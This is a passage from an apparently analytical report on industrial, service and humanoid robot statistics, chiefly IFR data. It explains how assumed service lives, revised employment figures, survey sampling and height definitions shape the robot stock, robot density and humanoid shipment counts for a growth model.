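The 12-year figure is below the 5.09 million calculated earlier for two reasons. In a growing market, the installation rate at the end of a year is about 4% above that year's average, so using the yearly total makes every figure in the table about 4% too low. The rest of the difference is because actual installations were above a smooth 9% growth path in most years since 2015. Adding up actual installations gives a similar range, from roughly 2.8 million robots with a 5-year life to 5.6 million with a 15-year life.

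The table also explains why 5% depreciation matched the IFR's stock so well. The two formulas give the same stock when

*d* = *g* / (e^(*gL*) − 1)

For a 12-year service life and 9% growth, the matching depreciation rate is 4.7%. It rises to about 7% if growth falls to 3%, and to one twelfth, or 8.3%, with no growth. Because the matching rate depends on growth as well as service life, a simulation of a boom with a fixed depreciation rate will gradually diverge from the stock the IFR would report, even if the rate matched perfectly at the start.

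In every row, the stock is a fixed multiple of installations. The multiple is 7.5 for a 12-year life and 4.1 for a 5-year life. If installations grow by 9% a year, the stock also grows by 9%, whichever multiple is correct. Under steady growth, assuming the wrong service life can therefore nearly halve the estimated starting stock without changing the growth rate or doubling time.

The error in the estimated stock is larger where growth is slow. Installations in Germany grew by about 2% a year between 2020 and 2025. At that pace, extending the service life from 12 to 15 years would raise the stock by 22%. China's stock grew by 21% a year from 2019 to 2024, and at that rate the same change would add only 5%, because few of its robots are old. The twelve-year rule may therefore understate how automated early adopters are relative to China.

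For the same reason, service life would have less effect on the size of the stock during an explosive expansion. In the toy example of automated factories that multiply 1.75-fold every two years, the stock is only 22% smaller with a 5-year life than with a 12-year life, and 2% larger with a 15-year life.

### When service life changes the growth rate

In Müller's regional chart, annual installations rose from 213,000 in 2014 to 415,000 in 2018, fell in 2019, jumped in 2021 and then stayed nearly flat until 2024. Because installations have grown so unevenly, the assumed service life affects the growth rate of the estimated stock. The IFR's estimate grew by an average of 11% a year from 2019 to 2024. If robots lasted only 5 years, the same installations would give a stock growing by about 8% a year.

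The growth rates differ because by 2019 the 5-year stock already consisted mostly of robots from the boom. The 12-year stock still included many robots sold from 2008 to 2013, when the market was small. Much larger numbers of new robots replaced these, so the stock kept growing quickly after sales had levelled off. Part of the 11% growth is therefore a delayed effect of the expansion in the 2010s.

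The delay will soon have the opposite effect, as the IFR begins to remove robots installed during the boom from its stock estimate. This table shows what would happen if factories kept installing 603,000 robots every year. The older installation figures are mostly sums from the regional chart, so they are slightly low.

| Year | Installed 12 years earlier | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 213,000 | 7.7% |
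| 2027 | 254,000 | 6.4% |
| 2028 | 297,000 | 5.3% |
| 2029 | 393,000 | 3.4% |
| 2030 | 415,000 | 3.0% |

The IFR expects installations to rise, so the slowdown should be milder than this. But unless the IFR changes its method, the jump in withdrawals between 2028 and 2029 will appear in the official stock regardless of when factories retire their robots. Owners replace robots at many different ages, which would spread the withdrawals over several years. A sudden change in the stock's growth rate around 2029 could therefore be a product of the IFR's withdrawal rule.

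A shift to short-lived robots would distort estimated growth in a different way. Suppose factories have long bought 100 durable robots a year, each lasting 12 years, so that they have 1,200. They then start buying 100 cheap robots a year as well, each lasting 4 years. After four years the factories have 1,600 working robots, and the number stops rising because every new cheap robot replaces a broken one. The IFR would keep counting the broken ones, so its estimate would grow by about 5% a year from the fourth year to the twelfth, reaching 2,400 while the actual stock stayed at 1,600.

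Official stock figures could be especially misleading for anyone looking for signs of a deployment-data flywheel. If better software makes cheap robot arms useful to many more businesses, sales could rise while the average life of a robot falls, and the official stock would overstate the growth in robots in use. Owners might also discard working robots early because newer ones are much better. Software updates could instead keep old arms useful for longer. A model should therefore keep durable and cheap robots in separate groups, record the year each group entered service, and test several lifetimes.

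Service life also affects growth directly if robots build other robots. The steady-growth formulas take the path of installations as given, but in such a model the number of new robots depends on how many are already working. Suppose a stock of robots can produce 30% of its own number each year. If 5% of the existing robots wear out each year, the stock grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. If 15% wear out, it grows by 15% a year and takes about five years to double.

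A starting stock that doesn't match the depreciation rate can cause similar errors. The IFR's estimate of 4.66 million robots in 2024 assumes a 12-year life. If a modeller starts from that figure and applies 15% depreciation, the calculated stock shrinks by 2% in 2025, a year of record installations. With 15% depreciation, the formulas imply a starting stock of about 2.6 million, which grows by about 8% that year.

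## Comparing countries by robot density

China has more industrial robots than any other country, but it also has far more factory workers to spread them among. To compare countries of different sizes, the IFR divides the stock by employment:

robot density = industrial robots in use / people employed in manufacturing × 10,000

A country with 50,000 robots and a million manufacturing workers has a density of 500 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR published the figures for 2025 on 12 November 2026, and Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* has the fullest version of the release. South Korea leads with 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers. The table compares these figures with those in two earlier IFR releases, *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) and *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

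| | 2023, published November 2024 | 2024, published April 2026 | 2025, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| European Union | 219 | 231 | 240 |
| North America | 197 | 204 | 214 |
| Asia | 182 | 131 | 144 |
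| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

Sweden ranks fifth in robot density for 2025 with 392 and Denmark sixth with 352, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The United States ranks eighth and China nineteenth.

Germany's robot density rises by 4 or 5% a year, as expected for a slowly growing fleet. The figures for China, South Korea and the world fluctuate in ways that no plausible change in the number of robots could explain. In all three cases, the likely cause is the number of workers used to calculate density.

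### China's workforce triples on paper

In November 2024 the IFR announced China's figure of 470 under the headline *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. The next edition, by Müller, reported 567 for 2024, which kept China in third place. In April 2026 the IFR revised the 2024 figure to 166, and China dropped to 22nd, although both versions put its stock at the same level of about 2 million robots.

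The IFR explained that it had used updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. In its November release, it identified the source as the National Economic Census.

Before the correction, the blogger ameliakmichael identified the problem in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* by dividing the IFR's 2023 robot stock for China by its density, which showed that the IFR must have assumed about 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to the 35.8 million in China's statistical yearbook, which covers only "urban non-private units" and so leaves out private companies and rural ones. The 2023 census counted 105 million people working for manufacturers of all kinds, plus 18 million self-employed.

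China's 43.5% share of the world stock at the end of 2024 comes to 2.03 million robots. Each way of counting workers gives a different density:

| Workers counted | Number | China's density, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban non-private units | 35.8 million | 567 |
| All manufacturing employers | 105 million | 193 |
| All employers plus the self-employed | 123 million | 165 |

The first row reproduces the IFR's old figure exactly, even though it combines robots from 2024 with workers from 2023. The last row comes within one robot of the new figure, so the IFR now appears to include the self-employed. (The blog's own estimate was 167, and an update to the post notes how close this is to the IFR's 166. But the 167 was for 2023 and left out the self-employed. The two differences happen to cancel.)

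It is unclear whether to include the self-employed, because the IFR may not treat every country alike. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices as sources of the employment data. For the United States, ameliakmichael found that the workforce implied by the IFR's figures matches a survey of company payrolls, which excludes the self-employed. Excluding them for China would raise its 2025 density from 193 to about 225, still well below the American figure.

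China is so large that the revision to its figure also lowered the world average. Müller gave an average of 177 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers for 2024, which implies 263 million manufacturing workers worldwide. The revised average of 132 implies 353 million. China accounts for 86 million of the 90 million added workers.

The old and new figures therefore can't form one series. IFR's *Global Robotics Race* put the world average at 151 for 2022. Comparing that with the 152 for 2025 would suggest that factories had hardly automated in three years, although the stock grew by about 9% in each of the last two. Growth rates that the IFR calculates within one edition are safer to use. The November release has China's density rising by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or almost 20% a year, which puts the 2020 figure at about 78 on the new basis.

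### South Korea falls and the world average leaps

South Korea's density fell by 13%, to 1,066, between the last two releases. Müller's figures imply that the country had about 392,000 robots and 3.2 million manufacturing workers in 2024. If the workforce had stayed the same, the new density would mean a stock of only 342,000. Since South Korea installed 30,000 robots in 2025, it would have had to withdraw 79,000. Under the twelve-year rule, these would be robots bought in 2013, and 79,000 is 44% of all the robots bought worldwide that year.

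The IFR must therefore have revised its figure for the number of workers, to about 3.7 million or slightly more. The November release doesn't mention the fall, but Müller says the IFR often has to use preliminary employment figures or estimates and revise them later, because employment data arrive long after robot data.

South Korea's robot density figure of 1,220 for 2024 looks like the mistake. It is 21% above the 2023 figure of 1,012, yet IFR data show the country installing a steady 31,000 or so robots a year since 2019. That many could have raised the stock by at most 9% in 2024, even if factories had scrapped none. Without the 2024 figure, density grows 2.6% a year, from 1,012 in 2023 to 1,066 in 2025, which is much more believable given flat installations.

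The world average has the opposite problem, because it rose by 15%, from 132 to 152, while the stock grew by 9%. Taken literally, the two averages mean that manufacturing lost 18 million workers in a year. China's density rose by 16%, and the 354,000 robots it installed could have added up to 17% to its stock, so China isn't the cause this time.

Between the same two releases, density rose by 4% in the European Union, 5% in North America and 10% in Asia. The world average can rise faster than all three if the calculation leaves out workers it previously counted in places with few robots. The IFR has probably lowered its employment figures for some other countries, or changed which countries the average covers. In either case, about two fifths of the rise in density came from something other than growth in the robot stock, so a modeller who wants the growth of the robot fleet should take it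 from the stock figures.

### Cars, electronics and small countries

Even with perfect employment data, a ranking by robot density would partly reflect what each country makes. Car and electronics factories bought 47% of the world's new robots in 2024, and South Korea is strong in both industries. Suppose two countries both have 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers in cars and electronics, and 100 per 10,000 in every other manufacturing industry. If cars and electronics employ 20% of factory workers in the first country and 5% in the second, their overall densities are 280 and 145. The first country looks almost twice as automated only because more of its factory workers are in those two industries.

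A small country's robot density can change quickly. The IFR points out that Singapore has a high density with fairly few robots because it has few manufacturing workers. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 workers and 5,000 robots, a new car plant with 1,000 robots and 2,000 workers would raise the density from 500 to 588 robots per 10,000 workers. The same plant would raise Germany's density by less than 2.

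Revisions to density figures can also be large. IFR's *Robot Race* said Singapore had the highest density "by far", ahead of South Korea. According to the April 2026 release, Singapore's density had grown by 13% a year since 2019 and South Korea's by 7%. Working backwards from the 2024 figures gives about 440 for Singapore in 2019 and 870 for South Korea, so Singapore now appears to have had about half South Korea's density that year.

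The robot stock in the numerator is also an estimate, and errors in it affect some countries more than others. Assuming a service life of 15 years instead of 12 would raise Germany's density to about 570 and China's to about 200, making Germany's 2.8 times China's instead of 2.4 times. The stock probably includes some robots outside manufacturing. Dividing the whole American stock by the published density gives close to the actual number of American manufacturing workers, which suggests that the IFR doesn't exclude robot arms in laboratories or bars before calculating density.

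### Adjusting for industry and wages

The usual correction for industry mix is to calculate density separately for each industry, then average the results with the same weights for every country:

adjusted density = Σ *w*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is a country's density in industry *i* and *w*ᵢ is that industry's share of employment in a common benchmark, such as the whole world. If cars and electronics get a weight of 10%, both invented countries above have a weighted density of 190.

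A simpler method is to leave out the car industry. The IFR's yearly report has separate figures for manufacturing without cars for over 20 countries. This helps more with Germany or Slovakia than with Singapore or Taiwan, where electronics affects the figures more than cars do.

Large differences can remain after adjusting for industry, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between areas of the United States. Some may reflect local suppliers, skills or a few enthusiastic companies.

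Wages matter because a robot has to cost less than the labour it saves. The IFR estimates that the arm is only about a third of the cost of a working system, according to Jurkat and colleagues, so a $30,000 arm might mean a $90,000 investment. If the system does the work of one person, it pays for itself in two years in a country where that person costs $45,000 a year, and in ten years where the person costs $9,000. A factory in the low-wage country may therefore be right not to buy one. Maintenance and interest, ignored here, would make both periods longer.

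A wage adjustment predicts each country's robot density from its wages and compares the prediction with the actual figure, so a low-wage country with an average density counts as a high adopter. Errors in the density figures carry over into the result. Any wage-adjusted ranking that used the old figure for China overstated its adoption relative to the prediction by a factor of about three, in addition to the upward adjustment for its lower wages.

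A model's starting stock should be the number of robots that exist, without either adjustment. The adjustments are more useful for choosing a target density. With present technology, a country that makes mostly clothes and food has little reason to approach South Korea's density, however long it has to catch up.

### How much room is left for catch-up

In a growth model, density is most useful for estimating how far robots could spread if other countries merely copied what the leaders already do. If employment stays constant, the number of robots needed to reach a target density *D*\* from the present density *D* is

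target stock = present stock × *D*\* / *D*

and at a yearly growth rate *g* the time needed is

years = ln(*D*\* / *D*) / ln(1 + *g*)

For the world to match Germany's robot density, the stock of 5.09 million robots would have to grow by a factor of 469/152, or 3.09, to 15.7 million. At 9% growth a year, that would take 1.127/0.0862, or about 13 years, until around the end of 2038.

| Target density | World stock needed | Years at 9% |
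|---|---|---|
| United States, 323 | 10.8 million | 9 |
| Germany, 469 | 15.7 million | 13 |
| Singapore, 873 | 29.2 million | 20 |
| South Korea, 1,066 | 35.7 million | 23 |

The world's robot stock could therefore grow at its present rate for more than a decade without any country exceeding Germany's current robot density, so a tripling of the stock by the late 2030s wouldn't be evidence of a deployment-data flywheel.

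The number of robots and years needed to reach Germany's density depends on the employment figures. With the unrevised world average for 2024, it would have taken 11.8 million robots and 11 years. A correction to Chinese labour statistics changed the average and raised these figures to 15.9 million robots and 14 years. If the world's manufacturing workforce shrank by 1% a year, density would rise faster than the stock and reach Germany's level in about 12 years, compared with 15 if the workforce grew by 1% a year.

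The assumed 9% growth would require a large increase in robot production. In the last year of the catch-up, factories would need to install about 1.9 million robots, more than three times as many as in 2025. If installations stayed at the 2025 level of 603,000 a year, the stock would eventually level off at 7.2 million under the twelve-year rule, and world density at 216, below the European Union's present figure.

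China alone could provide about a third of the catch-up. With 122 million workers, it would need 5.7 million robots to match Germany, which is about 3.4 million more than China has now and more than the current world total. Even if installations stopped growing, China's stock would approach 4.2 million and its density 350, above the present American figure. At the old density of 567, China would have appeared to have already overtaken Germany, with little ordinary catching up left to do. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR now considers the Chinese market far from saturated, with average growth of 5 to 10% a year likely through 2029.

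How quickly countries use this room for growth is harder to predict. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes the market analyst Samantha Mou, who sees faster growth in markets with low density. She expects robot shipments to grow by 12.5% a year in India through 2030, compared with 6.7% worldwide. China's record supports this pattern, but there are many exceptions. Singapore's density was already high in 2019, and it still grew by 13% a year through 2024. Mexico's density is only 64, up from 62 the year before, and its installations have fallen three years in a row. The European Union and North America both had densities of about 175 in 2020, but density then rose by 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America. Whether a country with low density adds more robots depends on its wages, investment and the kinds of factories it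 attracts.

Robot density can rise above the current leader's level. South Korea and Singapore are still adding robots, and better software could make robots worth buying for work that no country automates today. The ratio also has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as the number of workers falls toward zero. If a factory with 1,000 robots and 10,000 workers keeps the robots and halves its workforce, its density rises from 1,000 to 2,000 robots per 10,000 workers.

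In a model that uses an S-shaped curve, growth slows as the stock approaches a maximum. Setting that maximum at South Korea's robot density would limit the world to 35.7 million robots with today's workforce. In the toy example of self-multiplying factories, where the stock grows by 32% a year, robots would reach that number in seven years. The expansion would then end in the model only because the modeller had assumed a limit.

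## Counting service robots and humanoids

Industrial robots are a small minority of the robots sold each year. In 2025 suppliers sold 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots, according to the IFR release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, while factories installed 603,000 industrial robots. Service robots may matter more than welding arms in a model of AI-run machines, because many of them move among people and have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but the figures for them are much weaker.

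| | Sold in 2025 | Growth on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| – for transport and logistics | 117,500 | +21% |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | +37% |
| Medical robots | – | +19% |
| – for surgery | 8,400 | +57% |
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | – |

Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), while suppliers reported only 536 robots for care at home. Consumer robots make up more than 97% of the total across all categories, so the growth rate of that total will mostly be that of robot vacuum cleaners. The medical figure includes surgical machines that a surgeon steers by hand, so growth in their sales isn't evidence of greater autonomy.

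### A sample that changes every year

The IFR's service robot count covers the companies that answer a survey, plus some whose sales the statisticians find in annual reports and other public sources, whereas its industrial count is meant to cover almost every maker. The 2026 edition uses data from 238 suppliers, down from 294 the year before. Müller reports that the IFR knew of 944 service and medical robot producers in 2025, and that 51 of the 294 in that year's sample had not sold anything yet. Only about a quarter of the known producers therefore contributed sales.

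The IFR doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry, so Müller describes them as a minimum. How far they fall short depends on which companies are missing. The consumer sample in the 2025 edition had 45 companies with sales, and one large vacuum cleaner maker could change the consumer total by millions.

Growth rates within one edition of the IFR survey are more reliable than totals because they mostly compare the same companies. The IFR asks each supplier how many robots it sold and how many it offered for lease in both 2024 and 2025. Comparisons between editions also reflect changes in the sample, so the IFR strongly discourages them.

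The consumer figures show how large the error can be. If 34.2 million robots is 37% more than the year before, the 2024 total must have been

34.2 million / 1.37 = 25.0 million

A year earlier, the IFR had published a figure of 20.1 million for 2024. Dividing the new total by the old one would give growth of 70%, almost twice the true rate for the companies in the survey. The extra 4.9 million robots probably come from large suppliers that joined the sample or for which the IFR found better data, even though the number of suppliers fell.

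The same problem affects earlier years and other kinds of robot. The 2023 totals below come from *World Robotics 2024* (Müller, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), and the transport figure comes from an IFR release from the same year.

| | Growth within one edition | Apparent growth between editions |
|---|---|---|
| Professional robots, 2024 | +9% | −3% |
| Transport robots, 2024 | +14% | −9% |
| Cleaning robots, 2024 | +34% | more than +100% |
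| Medical robots, 2024 | +91% | +174% |
| Professional robots, 2025 | +24% | about +25% |
| Transport robots, 2025 | +21% | +14% |
| Consumer robots, 2025 | +37% | +70% |

The errors go in both directions. The 2025 total for professional service robots agrees well with the previous edition, but this is partly luck, since the figure for its largest component doesn't.

Growth rates taken from a single edition also have weaknesses. A company that went bankrupt is unlikely to fill in the survey, so the surviving companies' growth is probably somewhat faster than the industry's. Small categories can also show implausible growth. Sales of inspection and maintenance robots grew by 2,476% in 2024, to almost 2,800. That implies sales of about 110 in 2023, yet the previous edition had reported almost 400.

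For a longer trend, a modeller can multiply the growth factors from successive editions. Professional sales grew by 30% in 2023, 9% in 2024 and 24% in 2025:

1.30 × 1.09 × 1.24 = 1.76

This gives average growth of about 21% a year. The calculation still combines editions, against the IFR's advice, and each year's rate describes a different group of companies. But suppliers joining or leaving the sample can't create a false jump between years, as they can when someone compares totals.

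### Leased robots and the missing stock

Some suppliers keep ownership of their robots and charge customers to use them, an arrangement called robots-as-a-service. The IFR includes leasing and hiring in this category and counts the whole fleet available to customers, whereas for ordinary sales it counts only the robots sold that year. The fleet count is therefore a stock and shouldn't be added to sales, which are a flow.

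The leased fleet of professional robots grew by 31% in 2024, to just over 24,500. That implies a 2023 fleet of about 18,700, although the previous edition had put it at only 7,700. The fleet therefore gained roughly 5,800 robots in a year when suppliers sold 199,000. Leasing was still a minor part of the world market, but it is already the dominant business model for transport robots in the United States.

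A switch to leasing can make a growing market appear to shrink. Suppose a company sells 100 warehouse robots one year and leases out 100 the next. Its sales fall to zero, although customers have 100 more robots at work.

The IFR does not publish an operational stock for service robots that customers own. The steady-growth formula used for the industrial stock gives a rough estimate for professional robots. With annual sales of 250,000, growth of 21% a year and a service life of 5 years, the stock is about 810,000. With a 10-year life, it is 1.1 million. Both lifetimes are assumptions, and both estimates leave out sales missing from the sample, so the true fleet could be considerably larger.

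### How the IFR counts humanoids

The IFR first collected separate figures for humanoids in its survey for 2025. To count as a humanoid in the IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a robot must have a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception, and either legs or wheels, and it must operate autonomously, without remote control. Makers report machines up to 140 cm tall separately from taller ones. As with industrial robots, the IFR prefers installation figures but accepts shipments.

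The published figure of about 7,000 covers only the taller group, which the IFR describes as intended for commercial and professional uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the count also excludes consumer and military humanoids, and the IFR classifies medical ones separately.

Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers in their plants. Since the count includes robots bought by research institutions, its exclusion of research seems to depend on the market a robot is designed for, not on who buys it. It is also unclear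 how the IFR applies its autonomy rule, since the IFR says in its release that current applications often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

### Why other counts for 2025 are higher

Market research firms counted about twice as many humanoids as the IFR. TechNode (2026) reports Omdia's estimate of about 13,000, and Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* gives a higher one from International Data Corporation (IDC). Counterpoint Research expected shipments to rise 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, according to TMTPost's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). That implies about 16,000 in 2025.

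| 2025 | Humanoids |
|---|---|
| IFR, above 140 cm | about 7,000 |
| Omdia | about 13,000 |
| Counterpoint, implied | about 16,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 |

Height probably explains the largest part of the gap. Omdia attributed 5,168 robots to AgiBot, 4,200 to Unitree and 1,000 to UBTech, all Chinese companies. By June, Fortune (2026) quoted Omdia figures of over 5,000 for Unitree and a few hundred or less each for the American companies Tesla and Figure AI. Unitree's main model, the G1, is only about 1.3 metres tall. If Unitree had sold nothing else, removing its robots would cut Omdia's total to about 8,000, close to the IFR's. This is only a rough adjustment, because Unitree also makes taller humanoids and AgiBot also makes short ones.

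UBTech sets the threshold for a full-size humanoid at 160 cm. It reported selling 1,079 of them in 2025, an increase of 35,866%, which means that it sold three in 2024. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission (2026) repeats UBTech's claim to be the only company in the world that delivered more than 1,000 full-size humanoids. If the claim is true, the IFR's 7,000 must either include many robots between 140 and 160 cm or come from many small suppliers.

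Humanoid counts also depend on whether they include wheeled models. The IFR accepts a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, and AgiBot's range includes wheeled models as well as full-size and smaller ones, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). A count of only walking machines would be lower and would leave out some of the humanoids most likely to be doing factory work, where a flat floor makes legs unnecessary.

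A maker can quote orders, robots produced, robots shipped or robots in operation, and in a fast-growing market these are very different numbers. Suppose shipments double every six months and each robot takes three months to start work. The number that start work in a year is then 29% below the number shipped:

1 − 2^(−3/6) = 0.29

Of 13,000 robots shipped, only about 9,200 would have started work. The same delay between shipment and starting work would lower a count of industrial robots growing at 9% a year by only 2%. Orders come even earlier than shipments, and customers can cancel them.

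AgiBot has produced more humanoids than its recent shipment figures account for. It had produced 20,000 in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 5,168 in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026. The other 5,100 or so include robots shipped before 2025 or after June 2026, and any that were still in its warehouses.

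Sales to laboratories affect the totals too. IDC's count includes entertainment, scientific research and data collection, and China Daily (2026) reports that Unitree's robots are widely used in research and education. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, entertainment, research, education and data collection still took more than 60% of shipments, although their share had fallen (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). If they took at least 60% in 2025 as well, at most 6,400 of that year's 16,000 robots went to other uses, and some of those were too short to count as full-size. The IFR's 7,000 would then be too high for a strict count of full-size humanoids outside research and entertainment, which fits Bieller's account.

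Leasing is harder to adjust for. Chinese event organisers often rent small AgiBot humanoids for performances. If a rental company buys the robot, the maker records a sale, but if the maker keeps ownership, the IFR would normally treat it as part of a leased fleet. The humanoid survey has a tick box for leasing but no space for the number of robots, so the IFR can't separate sold robots from leased ones using the form alone.

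Revenue is a partial check on these counts. AgiBot's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026. That is a little over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) per robot shipped in both periods, so its reported growth in units is consistent with its revenue. UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in about 760,000 yuan each, nearly four times as much.

### Humanoids in 2026

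The counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The table combines three figures from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) with IDC's, reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and one from a Chinese industry committee, reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

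| First half of 2026 | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, China only | over 40,000 |

The two Chinese industry bodies report the highest figures. They may know of small domestic makers that foreign analysts miss, but they also have an interest in making the industry look large, and they may use a looser definition. The research firms' figures are a safer central range.

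Even figures from a single firm can be confusing. Koetsier gives China 95% of the market and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives it 77.9%, though both cite IDC. The higher figure is probably the share made by Chinese companies, and the lower one the share delivered to customers in China.

Counterpoint's latest count, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), is more than 16,000 humanoid shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. Most of the increase came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues. Counterpoint's August forecast of over 50,000 for the year now looks cautious, since only 12,000 more shipments in the last quarter would bring the total to 50,000. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000, quoted by Reuters, would require another 52,000 shipments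 in the last quarter on Counterpoint's count, more than three times the third-quarter figure.

Growth is easier to judge by comparing each firm's figures only with that firm's other figures. Counterpoint reported growth of nearly 300% for the first half of 2026, and IDC reported 432%. These rates imply each firm's total for the first half of 2025, and subtracting that from the firm's full-year 2025 total gives its total for the second half.

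| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | 5,500 | 10,600 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 4,700 | 13,300 | 25,000 |

The two firms' headline rates are far apart, but both sets of figures show shipments roughly doubling between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that shipments also doubled over the previous half-year, whereas IDC's imply that growth slowed from a factor of 2.8 to 1.9. At Counterpoint's pace, shipments would have reached about 18,000 in the third quarter of 2026, so the actual figure suggests a slight slowdown. These comparisons use rounded numbers and assume that neither firm has revised its 2025 totals.

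Mixing sources would give a much higher growth estimate. Going from the IFR's figure of 7,000 for 2025 to Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for 2026 would imply sevenfold growth, but Counterpoint expected roughly threefold.

### A humanoid on the factory floor

The IFR's definitions allow more than one way to classify a humanoid that works in a factory. An industrial robot can be fixed to a mobile platform, so a humanoid that handles parts automatically could qualify as one. But the IFR could also split it between the industrial and service counts, as it does with a wheeled robot that carries an arm. The same machine could also be reported in the dedicated survey, which has a box for industrial use.

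How a humanoid is counted may depend on which forms its maker fills in. The IFR gets its industrial figures from suppliers of industrial robots, while many humanoids come from young companies that sell nothing else. If those companies answer only the humanoid survey, their robots won't appear in industrial installations or the operational stock, even if they work beside robots that do. A maker that fills in several forms could cause the same robots to be counted more than once, so a modeller shouldn't add the 7,000 humanoids to the industrial or service totals without allowing for overlap.

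Counting manufacturing humanoids as industrial robots would currently raise industrial installations by only about 1%. Counterpoint attributes 13% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 to manufacturing, or about 2,900 robots, and 5% to warehousing, or about 1,100. Factories install roughly 300,000 industrial robots in half a year.

That could change quickly. Suppose factories take 6,500 humanoids in 2026 (13% of 50,000), and that number then quadruples every year while conventional robot installations keep growing by 9% a year. This illustrates the accounting and is not a forecast.

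| | Conventional robots | Factory humanoids | Growth of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 657,000 | 6,500 | – |
| 2027 | 716,000 | 26,000 | 12% |
| 2028 | 781,000 | 104,000 | 19% |
| 2029 | 851,000 | 416,000 | 43% |

If the industrial series left humanoids out, it would show 9% growth in each of these years. That growth might even slow, because some factories would buy a humanoid instead of an arm. Anyone who relied on that series alone would miss the expansion.

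### Putting the numbers into a model

Humanoids and service robots should enter a model as separate fleets with ranges, because no single count is reliable enough. These ranges are reasonable starting points:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Professional service robots sold, 2025 | 250,000–500,000 | The IFR's minimum, and double that as a test |
| Full-size humanoids sold, 2025 | 5,000–9,000 | The IFR's 7,000, with a margin for timing and missing makers |
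| All humanoids shipped, 2025 | 13,000–18,000 | Omdia to IDC |
| All humanoids shipped, 2026 | 50,000–90,000 | Counterpoint's forecast to Bank of America's |

The upper limit for professional robots and the margin around 7,000 are judgements.

Growth rates should come from a single edition of *World Robotics* or a single research firm. For professional robots, that gives 24% for 2025, but the rate is unsteady and was only 9% the year before. The humanoid market has recently grown by a factor of three or four a year, but it began with a few thousand machines, so that rate is a poor guide to the next decade. Averaging it with the growth of industrial robots would produce a rate that fits neither market.

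Adding up shipments gives an estimate of the humanoid fleet, since almost all the machines are new. Counterpoint's figures show about 54,000 shipped between January 2025 and September 2026, 70% of them in 2026. That is an upper limit on how many of these robots are in use, because some will have broken down or still be in storage.

A model of the deployment-data flywheel should also separate robots that do useful work from robots that only produce data. Of the 22,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses and about 4,200 to jobs as guides and shop assistants. Many of the others went to laboratories and to data-collection centres like those that use robots from the Chinese maker Leju. These robots can improve software, so the model should include them as a source of data. But their owners pay for the data directly, whereas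 in the flywheel data is a by-product of useful work, so counting these robots as workers would make the flywheel look further advanced than it is.

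## Setting a baseline growth rate

A baseline is the growth path to expect if the forces behind past growth continue unchanged. It is hard to estimate from the IFR's figures because installations have grown in bursts separated by flat stretches, and nearly all the recent growth comes from one country. The table's data for 2015 to 2023 come from Müller and colleagues, for 2024 from Müller, and for 2025 from the September 2026 figures.

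| Year | World installations | Change | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 254,000 | +15% | 69,000 | 185,000 |
| 2016 | 304,000 | +20% | 97,000 | 207,000 |
| 2017 | 400,000 | +32% | 156,000 | 244,000 |
| 2018 | 423,000 | +6% | 155,000 | 268,000 |
| 2019 | 387,000 | −9% | 145,000 | 242,000 |
| 2020 | 390,000 | +1% | 176,000 | 214,000 |
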